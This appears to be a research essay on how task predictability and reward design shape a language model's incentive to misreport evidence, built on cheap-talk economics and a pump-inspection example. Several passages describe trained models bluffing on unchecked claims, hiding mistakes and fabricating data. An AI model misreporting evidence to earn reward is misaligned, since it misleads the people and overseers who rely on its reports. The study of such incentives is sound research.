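# How task predictability changes a model's incentive to misreport its evidence

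## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models often report on material that the people relying on them have not read, such as test logs, accounts or search results. Suppose a model reads the result of a vibration test on a factory pump. The test is meant to detect cracked bearings, which are rare, and it has flagged this pump. The model must answer "fault" or "no fault". Mechanics later open the pump, and a grading program gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches what they find and 0 if it does not. The flag is evidence of a fault, but a model that has learned to maximize its reward may still answer "no fault", because cracked bearings are so rare that most flags are false alarms. Whoever reads that answer will not learn that the test flagged the pump.

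Does a model gain more from misreporting its evidence when the outcomes of its tasks are easy to predict or when they are hard to predict? Economists have long asked a similar question about human experts, and their theories disagree, partly because they use "predictable" in different senses. The answer matters to AI developers because they choose a model's training tasks and cannot yet assume that it will report its evidence faithfully. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) covered OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

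### From evidence to belief

The *reporter* is the person or model that holds private evidence and sends a report. The *evaluator* is the person, program or reward model (a second model that scores answers) that judges the report and so determines the reporter's reward. The *evidence* is the private signal itself, which in the pump example is the flag. The *base rate*, or prior, is how often each outcome occurs, and everyone knows it before any private evidence arrives. The *posterior belief* is the probability of each outcome given both the base rate and the evidence.

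Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 pumps have a cracked bearing, a base rate of 5%. The test flags 80% of the cracked pumps and 10% of the sound ones, which is 40 of the 50 cracked pumps and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 135 flagged pumps, 40 are cracked, so a flagged pump has about a 30% chance of a crack. The flag raises the probability of a fault almost sixfold, but "no fault" is still the better answer because it scores 0.70 on average on flagged pumps, against 0.30 for "fault".

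The same sum has a shorter form, which Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, set out for DNA scientists:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one account than under the other. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The prior odds of a crack are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 8 to 19, which is the same 30%. This form is useful because it separates the test from the base rate. If half of all pumps had cracked bearings, the same flag would give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, and "fault" would be the answer more likely to be rewarded. With this test, the answer to a flag that is more likely to be rewarded changes at a base rate of one in nine. Below that, a reward for matching the outcome gives the model an incentive to answer as if there were no flag.

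Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, built this reversal into a laboratory game. Each ball has a visible shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The ball is equally likely to come from an urn where shell and core always match or from one where the shell's color is unrelated to the core's. When six cores in ten are blue, a ball with an orange shell has a blue core one time in three. When eight in ten are blue, this rises to four times in seven, so a player who sees an orange shell does better to bet on a blue core.

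### Reporting evidence and reporting a conclusion

The answer "no fault" is honest if the factory asked the model what it concludes, because that is the outcome the model has most reason to expect. The same answer is a misreport if the factory asked what the model's evidence shows. To *misreport* is to report evidence other than what one saw, including by leaving it out or overstating it.

This distinction matters in court. For England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) tells expert witnesses to state how much more probable their observations would be if one side's account were true rather than the other's, and to make clear that this does not settle which account is more likely to be true. That judgement depends on all the evidence in the case and belongs to the judge or jury. As Hicks and colleagues put it, the scientist is responsible for the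 likelihood ratio and the court for the prior and posterior odds. A scientist who goes from "this match is very improbable if he is innocent" to "he is very probably guilty" commits the prosecutor's fallacy. The pump model makes the opposite error by letting its conclusion replace the evidence.

The loss matters when someone needs to combine evidence from several reports, even though "no fault" is right 70% of the time after a single flag. Suppose two models each read a separate test of the same pump, both tests raise a flag, and the errors of the two tests are independent. Each model answers "no fault", which reassures the manager. If both models had reported their flags, the manager could have multiplied the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 8 twice, giving odds of 64 to 19, or a 77% chance of a crack.

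A longer answer would avoid the problem by giving both the evidence and the conclusion ("the test raised a flag, but such faults are rare and the pump is probably sound"). Many grading schemes don't allow such an answer, and many questions ("is there a fault?") don't make clear which of the two the asker wants. How the evaluator interprets the answer can change the incentive to misreport. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives examples in which experts who know their own ability shade their reports towards what everyone expected if the evaluator takes the report as raw evidence, but exaggerate if the evaluator takes it as a conclusion.

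### Why anyone would believe the report

Typing "no fault" takes a model no more effort than typing "fault", and the factory cannot see the flag for itself. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that take no effort to send and that the listener cannot verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996) stress in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still inform. In their example, a worker knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has one demanding job and one easy job to fill. The employer can believe her if she prefers the job that suits her ability, because she then has no reason to lie, but learns nothing from her claim if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. When the two sides' interests partly agree, vague claims can be credible where precise ones would not be.

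The incentive to misreport therefore depends on what the reporter wants. In *reputational cheap talk*, the reporter wants the evaluator to think it is well informed. In *partisan cheap talk*, it wants to move the listener's decision in a given direction. The pump model doesn't quite fit either case, because a fixed formula scores its words directly, whereas in cheap talk the reporter benefits only through how the listener responds. This difference is one reason to be careful about applying results from economics directly to training. Cheap talk is a closer match when a human rater forms an opinion of the model from its answers.

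### Three meanings of "predictable"

A *skewed base rate* makes an outcome predictable in the sense that anyone can guess it without evidence. When a kitchen smoke alarm goes off, the cause is usually burnt toast, and a person in the next room can guess this without checking. The alarm is *contrary evidence* because it points to a fire, the outcome that the base rate makes less likely.

*Outcome noise* is how uncertain an outcome remains given the best available evidence, so a predictable task here is one with little noise. Tasks with similar base rates can have very different noise. For example, the sex of an unborn child and the winner of a penalty shoot-out between two well-matched football teams are both close to 50/50 without any evidence. A good scan removes almost all the uncertainty about the child's sex, but no amount of study beforehand makes the shoot-out much easier to predict.

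*Checkability* is the probability that the evaluator will see the outcome and be able to compare the report with it. Anyone can check yesterday's forecast of today's weather by looking out of the window. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) contrasts forecasts of weather, sport and stock returns with coverage of a foreign war, where readers may learn the truth late or never.

All three meanings apply to the factory. Cracked bearings may be rare or common. The crack may show up reliably under a good test, or depend on loads that nobody can foresee. The mechanics may open every pump or hardly any. The meanings also interact, because a noisier task leaves the reporter with weaker evidence, which the base rate more easily outweighs. If the likelihood ratio of the flag were 2 instead of 8, a reporter who saw the flag would do better to report "no fault" at any base rate of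 faults below one in three.

Predictability can have opposite effects depending on what it means, even within a single theory. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a news firm wants its readers to think its information is good. The more strongly readers already believe something, the less willing the firm is to print a story against it, so predictability in the sense of a skewed prior increases distortion. But the firm distorts less when readers are more likely to learn the truth afterwards, so predictability in the sense of checkability reduces distortion. Advice to "train honesty on predictable tasks" could therefore be good or bad, depending on which meaning the adviser has in mind.

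### How a reward shapes a report

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In a common version, the algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. "No fault" answers beat the average on about 70% of flagged pumps, and "fault" answers do so on about 30%, so over thousands of pumps the parameters drift towards "no fault". This can happen without the model wishing to deceive or thinking about the grader. Saying that a reward gives a model an *incentive* to misreport means only that misreporting has the higher expected reward and that training will tend to push the model towards it.

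Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) observed the effect of such an incentive in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked small models whether a piece of code had a bug. The answer "BUGGY" had to include an input on which the code fails, and it earned a reward *r* only if a checker confirmed the failure. The answer "CORRECT" earned a smaller reward *b* with no check. On a buggy program, "CORRECT" therefore always earned *b*, while an honest attempt earned *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding a failing input. Honesty has the higher expected reward when *pr* exceeds *b*, so it should survive in that case. Across seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty did not collapse in any run that started above this threshold, but it did in most runs that started well below it.

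On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the collapsed models had just lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, still ranked the two kinds correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the scores had shifted enough that its original threshold misclassified most of the puzzles on which the model bluffed. The ranking is good evidence of misreporting rather than ignorance, though it comes from a single model of three billion parameters. Predictability here means how checkable a claim is. Bluffing is rewarded because nobody tests the claim, and the base rate of bugs matters little.

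Training for honesty means choosing a reward that is highest when the model reports what it saw or believes. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a confession after its main answer, saying where it fell short of its instructions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it can't lower the reward for the main answer. Averaged over tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and confessing to broken instructions differs from accurately reporting a test result.

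Developers can reward only what they can observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can grade answers about temperature or rainfall, which the reports record, but not answers about sunshine, which nobody measured. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on behavioural feedback can guarantee an honest model, even if all of the feedback is correct. A model that has learned to say whatever its evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward in training as one that reports its beliefs. This does not mean that honesty training usually fails.

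At least in training, the factory can do better than grade on outcomes, because it has the test logs and can reward the model directly for reporting that the flag went up. The hope is that this habit carries over to evidence that nobody checks. Whether it does may depend on the *task mix*, meaning the shares of training tasks with different base rates, outcome noise and checkability.

### Where the evidence comes from

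Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and none is sufficient alone. Theory shows what a reporter would do if it always took the more rewarding option, and which assumption the result depends on, but it cannot show that any real reporter behaves that way. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

In laboratory experiments with people, the experimenter knows what each person saw and can therefore count misreports exactly. The experimenter can also change the base rate while holding the rest of the game fixed. But human subjects bring a dislike of lying that a training algorithm does not supply. Financial analysts' records come from careers with real money at stake, but researchers cannot see the analysts' private evidence. As Meloso and colleagues point out, studies of this kind cannot easily measure what reporters and evaluators know,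 so researchers have to infer misreporting from patterns in the forecasts.

Experiments with language models come closest to the case of the pump. Researchers can write the evidence into the prompt, set the reward and rerun the training. The results may still depend on the model and the task, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that nobody has tested whether their threshold holds for larger models or open-ended work.

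## Theory: reporters who want to look well informed

An evaluator who never sees a reporter's evidence can still judge the reporter by comparing its reports with what later happens. The careers of stock analysts and consultants depend on this kind of judgement, so they have a reason to choose reports that make them look well informed. The theory of reputational cheap talk describes when such a reporter will still report its evidence truthfully. Its main result is about predictability in the sense of a skewed base rate. Once one outcome is common enough, a reporter with contrary evidence gains by hiding it. Outcome noise matters only through its effect on the strength of the evidence. In the basic theory the evaluator always sees the outcome, so checkability does not vary.

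### From copying managers to a single reporter

The theory grew out of work on investment by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), who argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may ignore their own evidence and copy each other's decisions to protect their reputations. In their game, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has private evidence about whether the investment will be profitable. A smart manager's evidence is informative and a dumb manager's is noise, but neither knows which kind he is. Employers later see the decisions and the profits, and revise their opinion of each manager. If the first manager invests, the second may do the same even though his own evidence is unfavorable.

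Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required smart managers to make the same mistakes, so that a disagreement would make both managers look dumb. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that a simpler mechanism is usually enough. If the first manager invests, everybody then expects a profit to be more likely than a loss, so the second manager is in the same position as a single reporter who faces a skewed base rate.

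Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* sets out the general form of the game with a single reporter. The reporter sees evidence about an outcome and sends a report. An evaluator then sees the outcome, compares it with the report and revises its belief about the reporter's *ability*, or how informative the reporter's evidence tends to be. The reporter wants this belief to be as favorable as possible. It does not know its own ability, so it can reveal information about itself only through its evidence. The evaluator draws the best inference it can, given how it thinks the reporter behaves.

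### When truth pays

The simplest case has two outcomes and evidence that points to one or the other. The reporter's ability is a number *t* between 0 and 1. With probability *t* the evidence points to the true outcome, and otherwise it points to either outcome with equal probability, so it is right with probability (1 + *t*)/2. Neither the reporter nor the evaluator knows *t*, so both use its average, E*t*, and expect the evidence to be right with probability (1 + E*t*)/2.

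Suppose the evaluator trusts the reporter to report its evidence. A report that matches the outcome then suggests high ability and a miss suggests low ability, by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. The reporter therefore does best to name the outcome that it now thinks more likely. If *q* is the base rate of the common outcome, a reporter with contrary evidence will tell the truth only if that evidence outweighs the base rate:

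*q*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − E*t*)/(1 + E*t*) ≤ 1

This simplifies to *q* ≤ (1 + E*t*)/2. The same argument with the outcomes swapped gives a lower limit, so truthful reporting requires

(1 − E*t*)/2 ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + E*t*)/2

The upper limit is also the probability that the evidence is right. The reporter therefore does best by reporting truthfully as long as the evidence is right at least as often as a guess at the more common outcome would be. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, the base rate must be between 40% and 60% for truthful reporting to be the best strategy. If it is right 90% of the time, the range is 10% to 90%. A noisy task narrows this range in the same way as low ability.

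Inside and outside this band, a reporter who wants a good reputation makes the same choice as one who receives an accuracy reward (1 for a match and 0 for a miss). The choices are the same because, in this symmetric case, a correct report of a rare outcome earns no more credit than a correct report of a common one.

### The crystal balls

The crystal-ball game of Meloso and colleagues is an example of this case. The ball is equally likely to come from the informative urn, where shell and core match, or from the uninformative one. So average ability is 1/2, the shell matches the core three times in four, and the upper limit on the base rate is 3/4. The reporter's reward is proportional to the evaluator's *assessment*, the probability that the evaluator assigns to the informative urn. To keep the game simple, Meloso and colleagues let reporters call an orange shell blue but not a blue shell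 orange.

A trusting evaluator who sees a match reasons that the informative urn always produces one and the uninformative urn does so half the time, which gives an assessment of 2/3. A miss rules out the informative urn, so the assessment is 0.

A reporter sees an orange shell and earns 2/3 if its report matches the core's color, and 0 otherwise. When six cores in ten are blue, the orange shell leaves a 1/3 chance that the core is blue. Reporting orange then earns 0.44 on average, twice the 0.22 from reporting blue, so the reporter does better by telling the truth. When eight cores in ten are blue, that chance is 4/7. Reporting orange then earns 0.29 on average and reporting blue earns 0.38, so the reporter does better by misreporting what it saw.

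Meloso and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing incentives. When blue cores are common, the informative urn holds more blue shells than the uninformative one, so a blue report in itself makes the reporter look well informed. If the evaluator never saw the core, the reporter would always say "blue". But the evaluator does see the core, which discourages a false "blue" because it might not match. This second incentive is stronger as long as an orange shell makes an orange core more likely than a blue one.

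### How suspicion changes the incentive

These calculations assume that the evaluator trusts the reporter completely. A suspicious evaluator learns less from a blue report, so it gives less credit for a match and less blame for a miss. If the evaluator believes the reporter would report an orange shell truthfully with probability *f*, then by Bayes' rule a blue report earns 2/(4 − *f*) if the core is blue and 2(1 − *f*)/(4 − 3*f*) if it is orange. At full trust (*f* = 1) these are 2/3 and 0, as before. At zero trust (*f* = 0) both are 1/2, because a reporter who always says blue reveals nothing. An orange report still earns 2/3 for a match and 0 for a miss, because a reporter can't fake one.

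After an orange shell, the odds of a blue core against an orange one are *q* to 3(1 − *q*). Misreporting gains 2/(4 − *f*) if the core is blue. If the core is orange it costs the difference between 2/3 and the assessment for a blue miss, which works out at 2/[3(4 − 3*f*)]. Weighting the gain and the cost by the odds shows that misreporting pays when

*q* > (4 − *f*)/[4(2 − *f*)]

This threshold is 3/4 with full trust and falls to 0.58 when trust is one half. With no trust it is 1/2, so any skew gives the reporter an incentive to misreport.

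Trust can therefore be self-fulfilling. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the reporter does the best it can given the evaluator's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. At a base rate of 0.6 there are three. If the evaluator expects the truth, truth pays and the evaluator is right to expect it. If the evaluator expects every orange shell to become a blue report, saying blue earns a safe 0.50 against 0.44 for the truth, and the suspicion is also correct. In between lies a mixed equilibrium, in which the reporter is indifferent and tells the truth with probability

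*f** = (8*q* − 4)/(4*q* − 1)

which is 4/7 at this base rate. Above 3/4 even complete trust cannot make truth pay, so only the misreporting equilibrium remains.

The claim that skewed base rates cause misreporting thus depends on which equilibrium people reach when the base rate is below 3/4. In the mixed equilibrium, truthfulness rises with the base rate, from 57% at 0.6 to 89% at 0.7. But that equilibrium is fragile, because slightly more trust from the evaluator makes truthful reporting strictly better, and slightly less makes misreporting strictly better. Meloso and colleagues offer one reason to expect the truthful equilibrium instead. They assume that people think only a few steps ahead, starting from an evaluator who believes every report. At a base rate of 0.6, the best reply to such an evaluator is to tell the truth, which justifies the evaluator's trust at every further step. The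 argument works for any starting trust above 4/7. Their human subjects misreported more at 0.8 than at 0.6, but they misreported often at both.

Reporters as a group gain nothing from the misreporting equilibrium. The evaluator ignores their reports and leaves every assessment at 1/2, which is also the average assessment when everyone is truthful. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the equilibrium instead hurts people who need the evidence for a decision and future employers who want to know how able the reporter is.

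### Evidence that comes in degrees

A reporter with yes-or-no evidence can lie only by reporting the opposite of what it saw. Most evidence comes in degrees, so a reporter can also misreport it slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full truthfulness then fails in almost every version of the game. Where it does hold, an arbitrarily small change in the prior beliefs or in the reporter's rewards can break it. Truthfulness fails because a reporter who expects to be believed would report whichever evidence gives it the best expected reputation, and this is rarely the evidence it saw.

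Forecasters who lie usually shift their forecasts towards what everyone expected. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) derives the size of the shift for outcomes and evidence that follow bell curves. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 6%. If the evidence is as precise as the common expectation, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 4%. If the forecaster honestly reports 4%, an evaluator can work backwards and infer that the evidence pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so evidence pointing to 4% would probably turn out closer to the truth and look more expert. To make the evaluator infer 4%, the forecaster must report 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

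More generally, if the evidence deserves a weight of *w* in the best estimate, a forecaster whom the evaluator trusts gives it a weight of *w*². Strong evidence that deserves a weight of 0.9 gets 0.81, while weak evidence that deserves 0.2 gets only 0.04. The proportional loss is greatest when the private evidence adds least to what everyone already knew.

Such shading cannot last if the evaluator understands it. Once the evaluator knows that a forecast of 3% means evidence of 6%, the forecaster has to shade further to create the same impression, and the evaluator adjusts again. The only stable reports are vague ones that each cover a range of evidence. An evaluator can interpret these correctly on average but cannot recover the exact evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory therefore predicts shaded reports when evaluators take them at face value, and imprecise reports when evaluators understand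 the incentive.

*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a game in which the reporter's evidence has a direction and a strength between 0 and 1. At most two different reports survive in equilibrium, so the reporter can say which way its evidence points but cannot credibly say how strongly. To see why, suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely, average ability is 1/2, and the reporter has evidence of strength 0.9, which gives it a 72.5% chance of being right. Claiming a strength of 0.9 raises its reputation by 0.62 if it is right and lowers it by 1.64 if it is wrong, for an average change of zero. Claiming 0.5 raises it by 0.40 or lowers it by 0.67, for an average gain of 0.11. The reporter therefore understates its evidence, because a strong claim hurts its reputation more when wrong than it helps when right.

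Suppose reporters tried to use both "probably a fault" and "almost certainly a fault". A reporter whose evidence lay on the border between them would prefer the milder phrase. Reporters just above it would too, so the border would move up until nobody used the stronger phrase.

Informative reports also stop being credible at less skewed base rates when the evidence is graded. With average ability of 1/2, no informative report is credible in this game once the base rate passes about 0.507. The evidence points the right way 62.5% of the time, so a reporter who saw only its direction could be truthful up to a base rate of 0.625. No reputation, however good, makes a reporter credible beyond a base rate of 2/3.

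The exact figures are less certain than the general loss of detail. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a variant in which three reports survive, by assuming that worthless evidence tends to look extreme. In the bell-curve game, a forecaster can always say whether its evidence lies above or below the common expectation, however certain that expectation is. A tight forecast of growth is predictable, but evidence is still equally likely to fall on either side of it. Communication fails in the two-outcome case because the prior is lopsided, and a question with only two outcomes cannot be predictable without a lopsided prior.

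In *Reputational cheap talk*, reporters remain fully truthful in two special cases. In the first, there is no prior information, so there is no common expectation to shade reports towards. In the second, the evidence is either exactly right or worthless, and the outcome can take any value on a continuous scale. For example, a reporter who has read an exact pressure from a gauge gains nothing by naming a more typical pressure, because any other single number is almost certain to be wrong. The second case suggests that a question with many possible answers may give less reason to misreport than a yes-or-no question about the same material, provided the evaluator rewards only an exact match.

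### Reporters who know how good they are

So far the reporter has known no more about its ability than the evaluator. An analyst who has watched many of her own forecasts succeed knows more, and so might a language model that can tell a clear test log from a garbled one. This knowledge gives the reporter an incentive to move its report away from the common expectation. Good evidence moves a reporter's beliefs further from the base rate than poor evidence does, so an unusual conclusion is a sign of ability.

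When the common outcome has a base rate of 80%, a strong reporter, whose evidence is right 90% of the time, puts that outcome at 31% after seeing contrary evidence. A weak reporter, whose evidence is right 60% of the time, still puts it at 73%. If each reporter named the outcome it thought more likely, only strong reporters would ever name the rare one. The evaluator would then take any report of the rare outcome as proof of strength, even when the report turned out wrong, so weak reporters would want to name the rare outcome too.

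In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, strong reporters always report contrary evidence and weak reporters sometimes do. A weak reporter that does so reports its evidence faithfully and misstates only its conclusion, though this can look like exaggeration to the evaluator because the reporter names an outcome it thinks unlikely. Some information reaches the evaluator at any base rate, however skewed, so the sharp cut-off of the basic game disappears.

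With graded evidence, reporters again have an incentive to exaggerate if the evaluator treats the report as a conclusion, and to shade if the evaluator treats it as raw evidence. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, abler reporters shade less. Their early work on the bell-curve game suggests that a little self-knowledge is not enough to reverse the shading.

### The assumptions that carry the result

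The threshold of 3/4 depends on what worthless evidence looks like. In the crystal-ball game, half the shells in the uninformative urn are orange at every base rate. When blue cores are common, an orange shell is therefore a hint that the urn is uninformative, and the reporter has a reason to hide it. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed a condition that removes this hint, and Ottaviani and Sørensen examine it. Under this condition, worthless evidence points each way exactly as often as good evidence does overall, so a single reporter can be truthful in equilibrium at any base rate.

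In the factory pump example, suppose that 10% of pumps have a crack. A good test gives the right result 80% of the time for both cracked and sound pumps, so it flags 26% of all pumps. A poor test flags pumps at random. The evaluator thinks the language model is equally likely to be reading either test, and trusts it to report the result. Each reputation below is the average probability the evaluator gives to the test being good after seeing the pump opened.

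| Share of pumps a poor test flags | Chance of a crack after a flag | Reputation from reporting the flag | Reputation from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 26% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In both rows the flagged pump is probably sound, so an accuracy reward favors "no fault". But in the second row, a model rewarded for its reputation does better to report the flag. Correctly flagging a cracked pump raises its reputation to 0.75, while a clean result on a sound pump raises it only to 0.52, because a poor test would produce that clean result much more often than a correct flag. If the poor test flagged only 5% of pumps, the model would instead gain by inventing flags, because reporting a flag would raise its reputation to at least 0.80 even if the pump were sound.

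Ottaviani and Sørensen regard the condition as a knife-edge because, for given sources of evidence, it holds at only one base rate. It would be a coincidence for it to hold exactly, but truthful reporting does not require that, and the example shows that a skewed base rate does not by itself make it advantageous to hide contrary evidence. Unlike a plain accuracy reward, an evaluator who knows how bad evidence arises can give extra credit for a surprising report that proves correct.

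The basic game also assumes that the reward is proportional to the evaluator's belief, so that a rise and an equal fall cancel out. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) drops this assumption. Its expert can recommend an action outright or add a condition, such as a symptom that a patient should wait for. The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, and adding it lets the patient find out whether he is. An expert who would lose more from a bad result than he would gain from a good one may leave the condition out to avoid the test. In one example, the expert has a 25% chance of being competent and a reputational reward that grows with the square root of that probability. He includes the condition only if the largest possible reputational reward is less than about three times the value he puts on the patient making the right choice.

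The action in Davies's game is equally likely to be good or bad, so this kind of omission does not need a skewed base rate. Outcome noise also has a more complicated effect than in the two-outcome game, where better evidence always widened the range in which truthful reporting was in the reporter's interest. In Davies's game, a more predictive condition is more useful to the patient but is also a stricter test of the expert, and an expert who cares enough about his reputation becomes *less* willing to reveal it.

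Adding reporters doesn't change the incentive to misreport if their evidence is independent and each one's reward is a simple average over the evaluator's beliefs. This doesn't hold for contests with a single winner or when a judge must choose whom to believe. For example, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who picks between an expert and a quack, and the game has an equilibrium in which the expert reports the exact truth.

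The evaluator in the basic game always sees the outcome, but a trusting evaluator in the crystal-ball game might see the core only some of the time. At a base rate of 0.6, an unchecked blue report would earn 0.55, while the truth would still earn 0.44 on average, so the reporter does better by telling the truth only if the evaluator sees the core at least 31% of the time. At a base rate of 0.8, the reporter does not do better by telling the truth even if the evaluator sees every core.

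Random checks are the easy case because the reporter cannot influence them. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert recommends either a risky option, which may visibly succeed or fail, or a safe one, which leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. If calling an orange shell blue also left the assessment at 1/2, the reporter would misreport even at a base rate of 0.6, where telling the truth is worth only 0.44. A factory creates much the same incentive if its mechanics open only the pumps that the model reports as faulty, because a "no fault" report is then never tested.

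## Theory: reporters who want to sway a decision or avoid being caught

Some reporters care less about looking well informed than about what the listener does next. A salesman wants the sale, for example, and a department wants a bigger budget. In models of partisan cheap talk, such a reporter can credibly pass on more detail when outcomes are harder to guess. But if only the fear of being caught keeps a reporter honest, lying is safer when outcomes are hard to predict. Both results can hold because the first depends on how widely outcomes vary before anyone has evidence, and the second on how much noise remains after the evidence is in.

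### Why a biased reporter can give only ranges

Suppose a repair firm supplies the model that reads a wear gauge on the factory's pumps. Wear runs from 0 for a new bearing to 1 for a ruined one, and every value is equally likely. The factory wants its spending on a pump to equal the wear, in suitable units. The repair firm has trained the model with a reward that is highest when the factory overspends by a small fixed amount *b*, called the model's *bias*. Each side's loss is the squared difference between actual spending and its preferred amount.

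Let *b* be 0.04. A model that reads 0.40 does best if the factory spends 0.44, so it would report 0.44 to a factory that believed exact figures. A factory that understood this would subtract 0.04 from every report. The model would then have to add 0.08, the factory would subtract 0.08, and so on without end, so no exact figure is credible.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that ranges can still be credible. (Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem stands.) In the pump example, the finest credible report places the wear in one of four intervals: 0 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.18, 0.18 to 0.51, or 0.51 to 1. The factory then spends the midpoint of the reported interval. A model that reads 0.40 does best if the factory spends 0.44. Reporting the true interval leads to spending of 0.345, which is closer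 to 0.44 than the 0.755 it would get by reporting the top interval, so it does better by telling the truth. The intervals are too coarse for the model to exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration raises spending too far.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the boundaries between them. A model that reads a value *t* exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two intervals, so the spending it prefers, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between their midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ₁ and the upper one ℓ₂, the midpoints are *t* − ℓ₁/2 and *t* + ℓ₂/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4*b*. The same holds at every boundary:

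ℓ*ⱼ*₊₁ = ℓ*ⱼ* + 4*b*

The model has an incentive to exaggerate upwards, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The highest readings therefore get the vaguest reports.

Now let the possible values cover a range of length *S*, which was 1 above. The lengths of *N* intervals must add up to *S*, so *N*ℓ₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = *S*. The first interval must have a positive length, which requires *N*(*N* − 1) < *S*/(2*b*). The largest number of intervals is therefore

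*N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2*S*/*b*), rounded up to a whole number

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula, with a range of length 1, for a test in which language models play the game.

The formula gives the maximum number of intervals. The game also has an equilibrium with each smaller number, down to one, where the factory ignores the model. Before the gauge is read, both sides' expected losses are lowest in the equilibrium with the most intervals. If the model could commit to reporting exact readings, the factory would always know the true wear, and the model's average loss would fall from 0.0148 with four intervals to 0.0016. In either case the factory's average spending equals the average wear, so the bias hurts both sides by making the spending on each pump less accurate, without raising spending overall.

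### What a wider spread of outcomes changes

The spread and the bias affect the number of intervals only through the ratio *S*/*b*. Doubling both leaves the number unchanged, because it amounts to measuring wear in different units. Shrinking the spread with the bias fixed has the same effect on the number as increasing the bias.

The wear falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ/*S*, and its variance around the midpoint is then ℓ²/12. The factory's remaining average squared error is therefore the sum of ℓ³ over all the intervals, divided by 12*S*. The table applies this formula to a bias of 0.04.

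| Spread of outcomes | Intervals | Lengths | Error that remains | Share of the original variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 | 16% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.007, 0.167, 0.327 | 0.0066 | 32% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.087, 0.247 | 0.0039 | 42% |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.0021 | 100% |

When outcomes are less predictable, the model can make finer reports, and a larger share of the evidence reaches the factory. The factory's error is still larger in absolute terms, because there was more uncertainty to begin with. Substituting the lengths into the sum gives *S*²/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The first term is the error that *N* equal intervals would leave, and the second is the extra error from the unequal lengths caused by the bias. The total rises steadily with the spread. Once the spread falls to four times the bias, the model's reports carry no information, but the factory's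 own guess is then more accurate than it was with four intervals and a spread of 1.

Predictability here is the numerical counterpart of a skewed base rate. It makes the reporter less candid, just as a sufficiently skewed base rate stops a reporter from revealing contrary evidence in reputational cheap talk. The mechanism is different, though, and depends on a bias that stays fixed while the spread changes. A repair firm has such a bias if it gains from a fixed amount of extra work on each pump. If the firm instead wanted spending to be higher by 4% of the possible range, the ratio of bias to spread would never change and predictability would have no effect.

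### Only uncertainty that the evidence can resolve counts

The gauge in this example shows the wear exactly, but most evidence leaves some doubt. Whether that doubt matters depends on how it affects the range of the model's best estimates. Suppose the right amount to spend is the sum of visible wear and damage from future loads that nobody can foresee, each between 0 and 1/2. The total can vary over a range of 1, but the model's best estimate varies only over a range of 1/2, so the model can use three intervals instead of four. It could still use three if the unforeseeable damage doubled or disappeared.

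Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014) proved in general that, with squared losses, the riskiness of what the reporter cannot know does not affect the quality of its reports, because it adds the same amount to everyone's expected loss regardless of what the reporter says. With other losses, lopsided noise can make reports worse or better, and in some cases it allows the reporter to reveal everything it knows.

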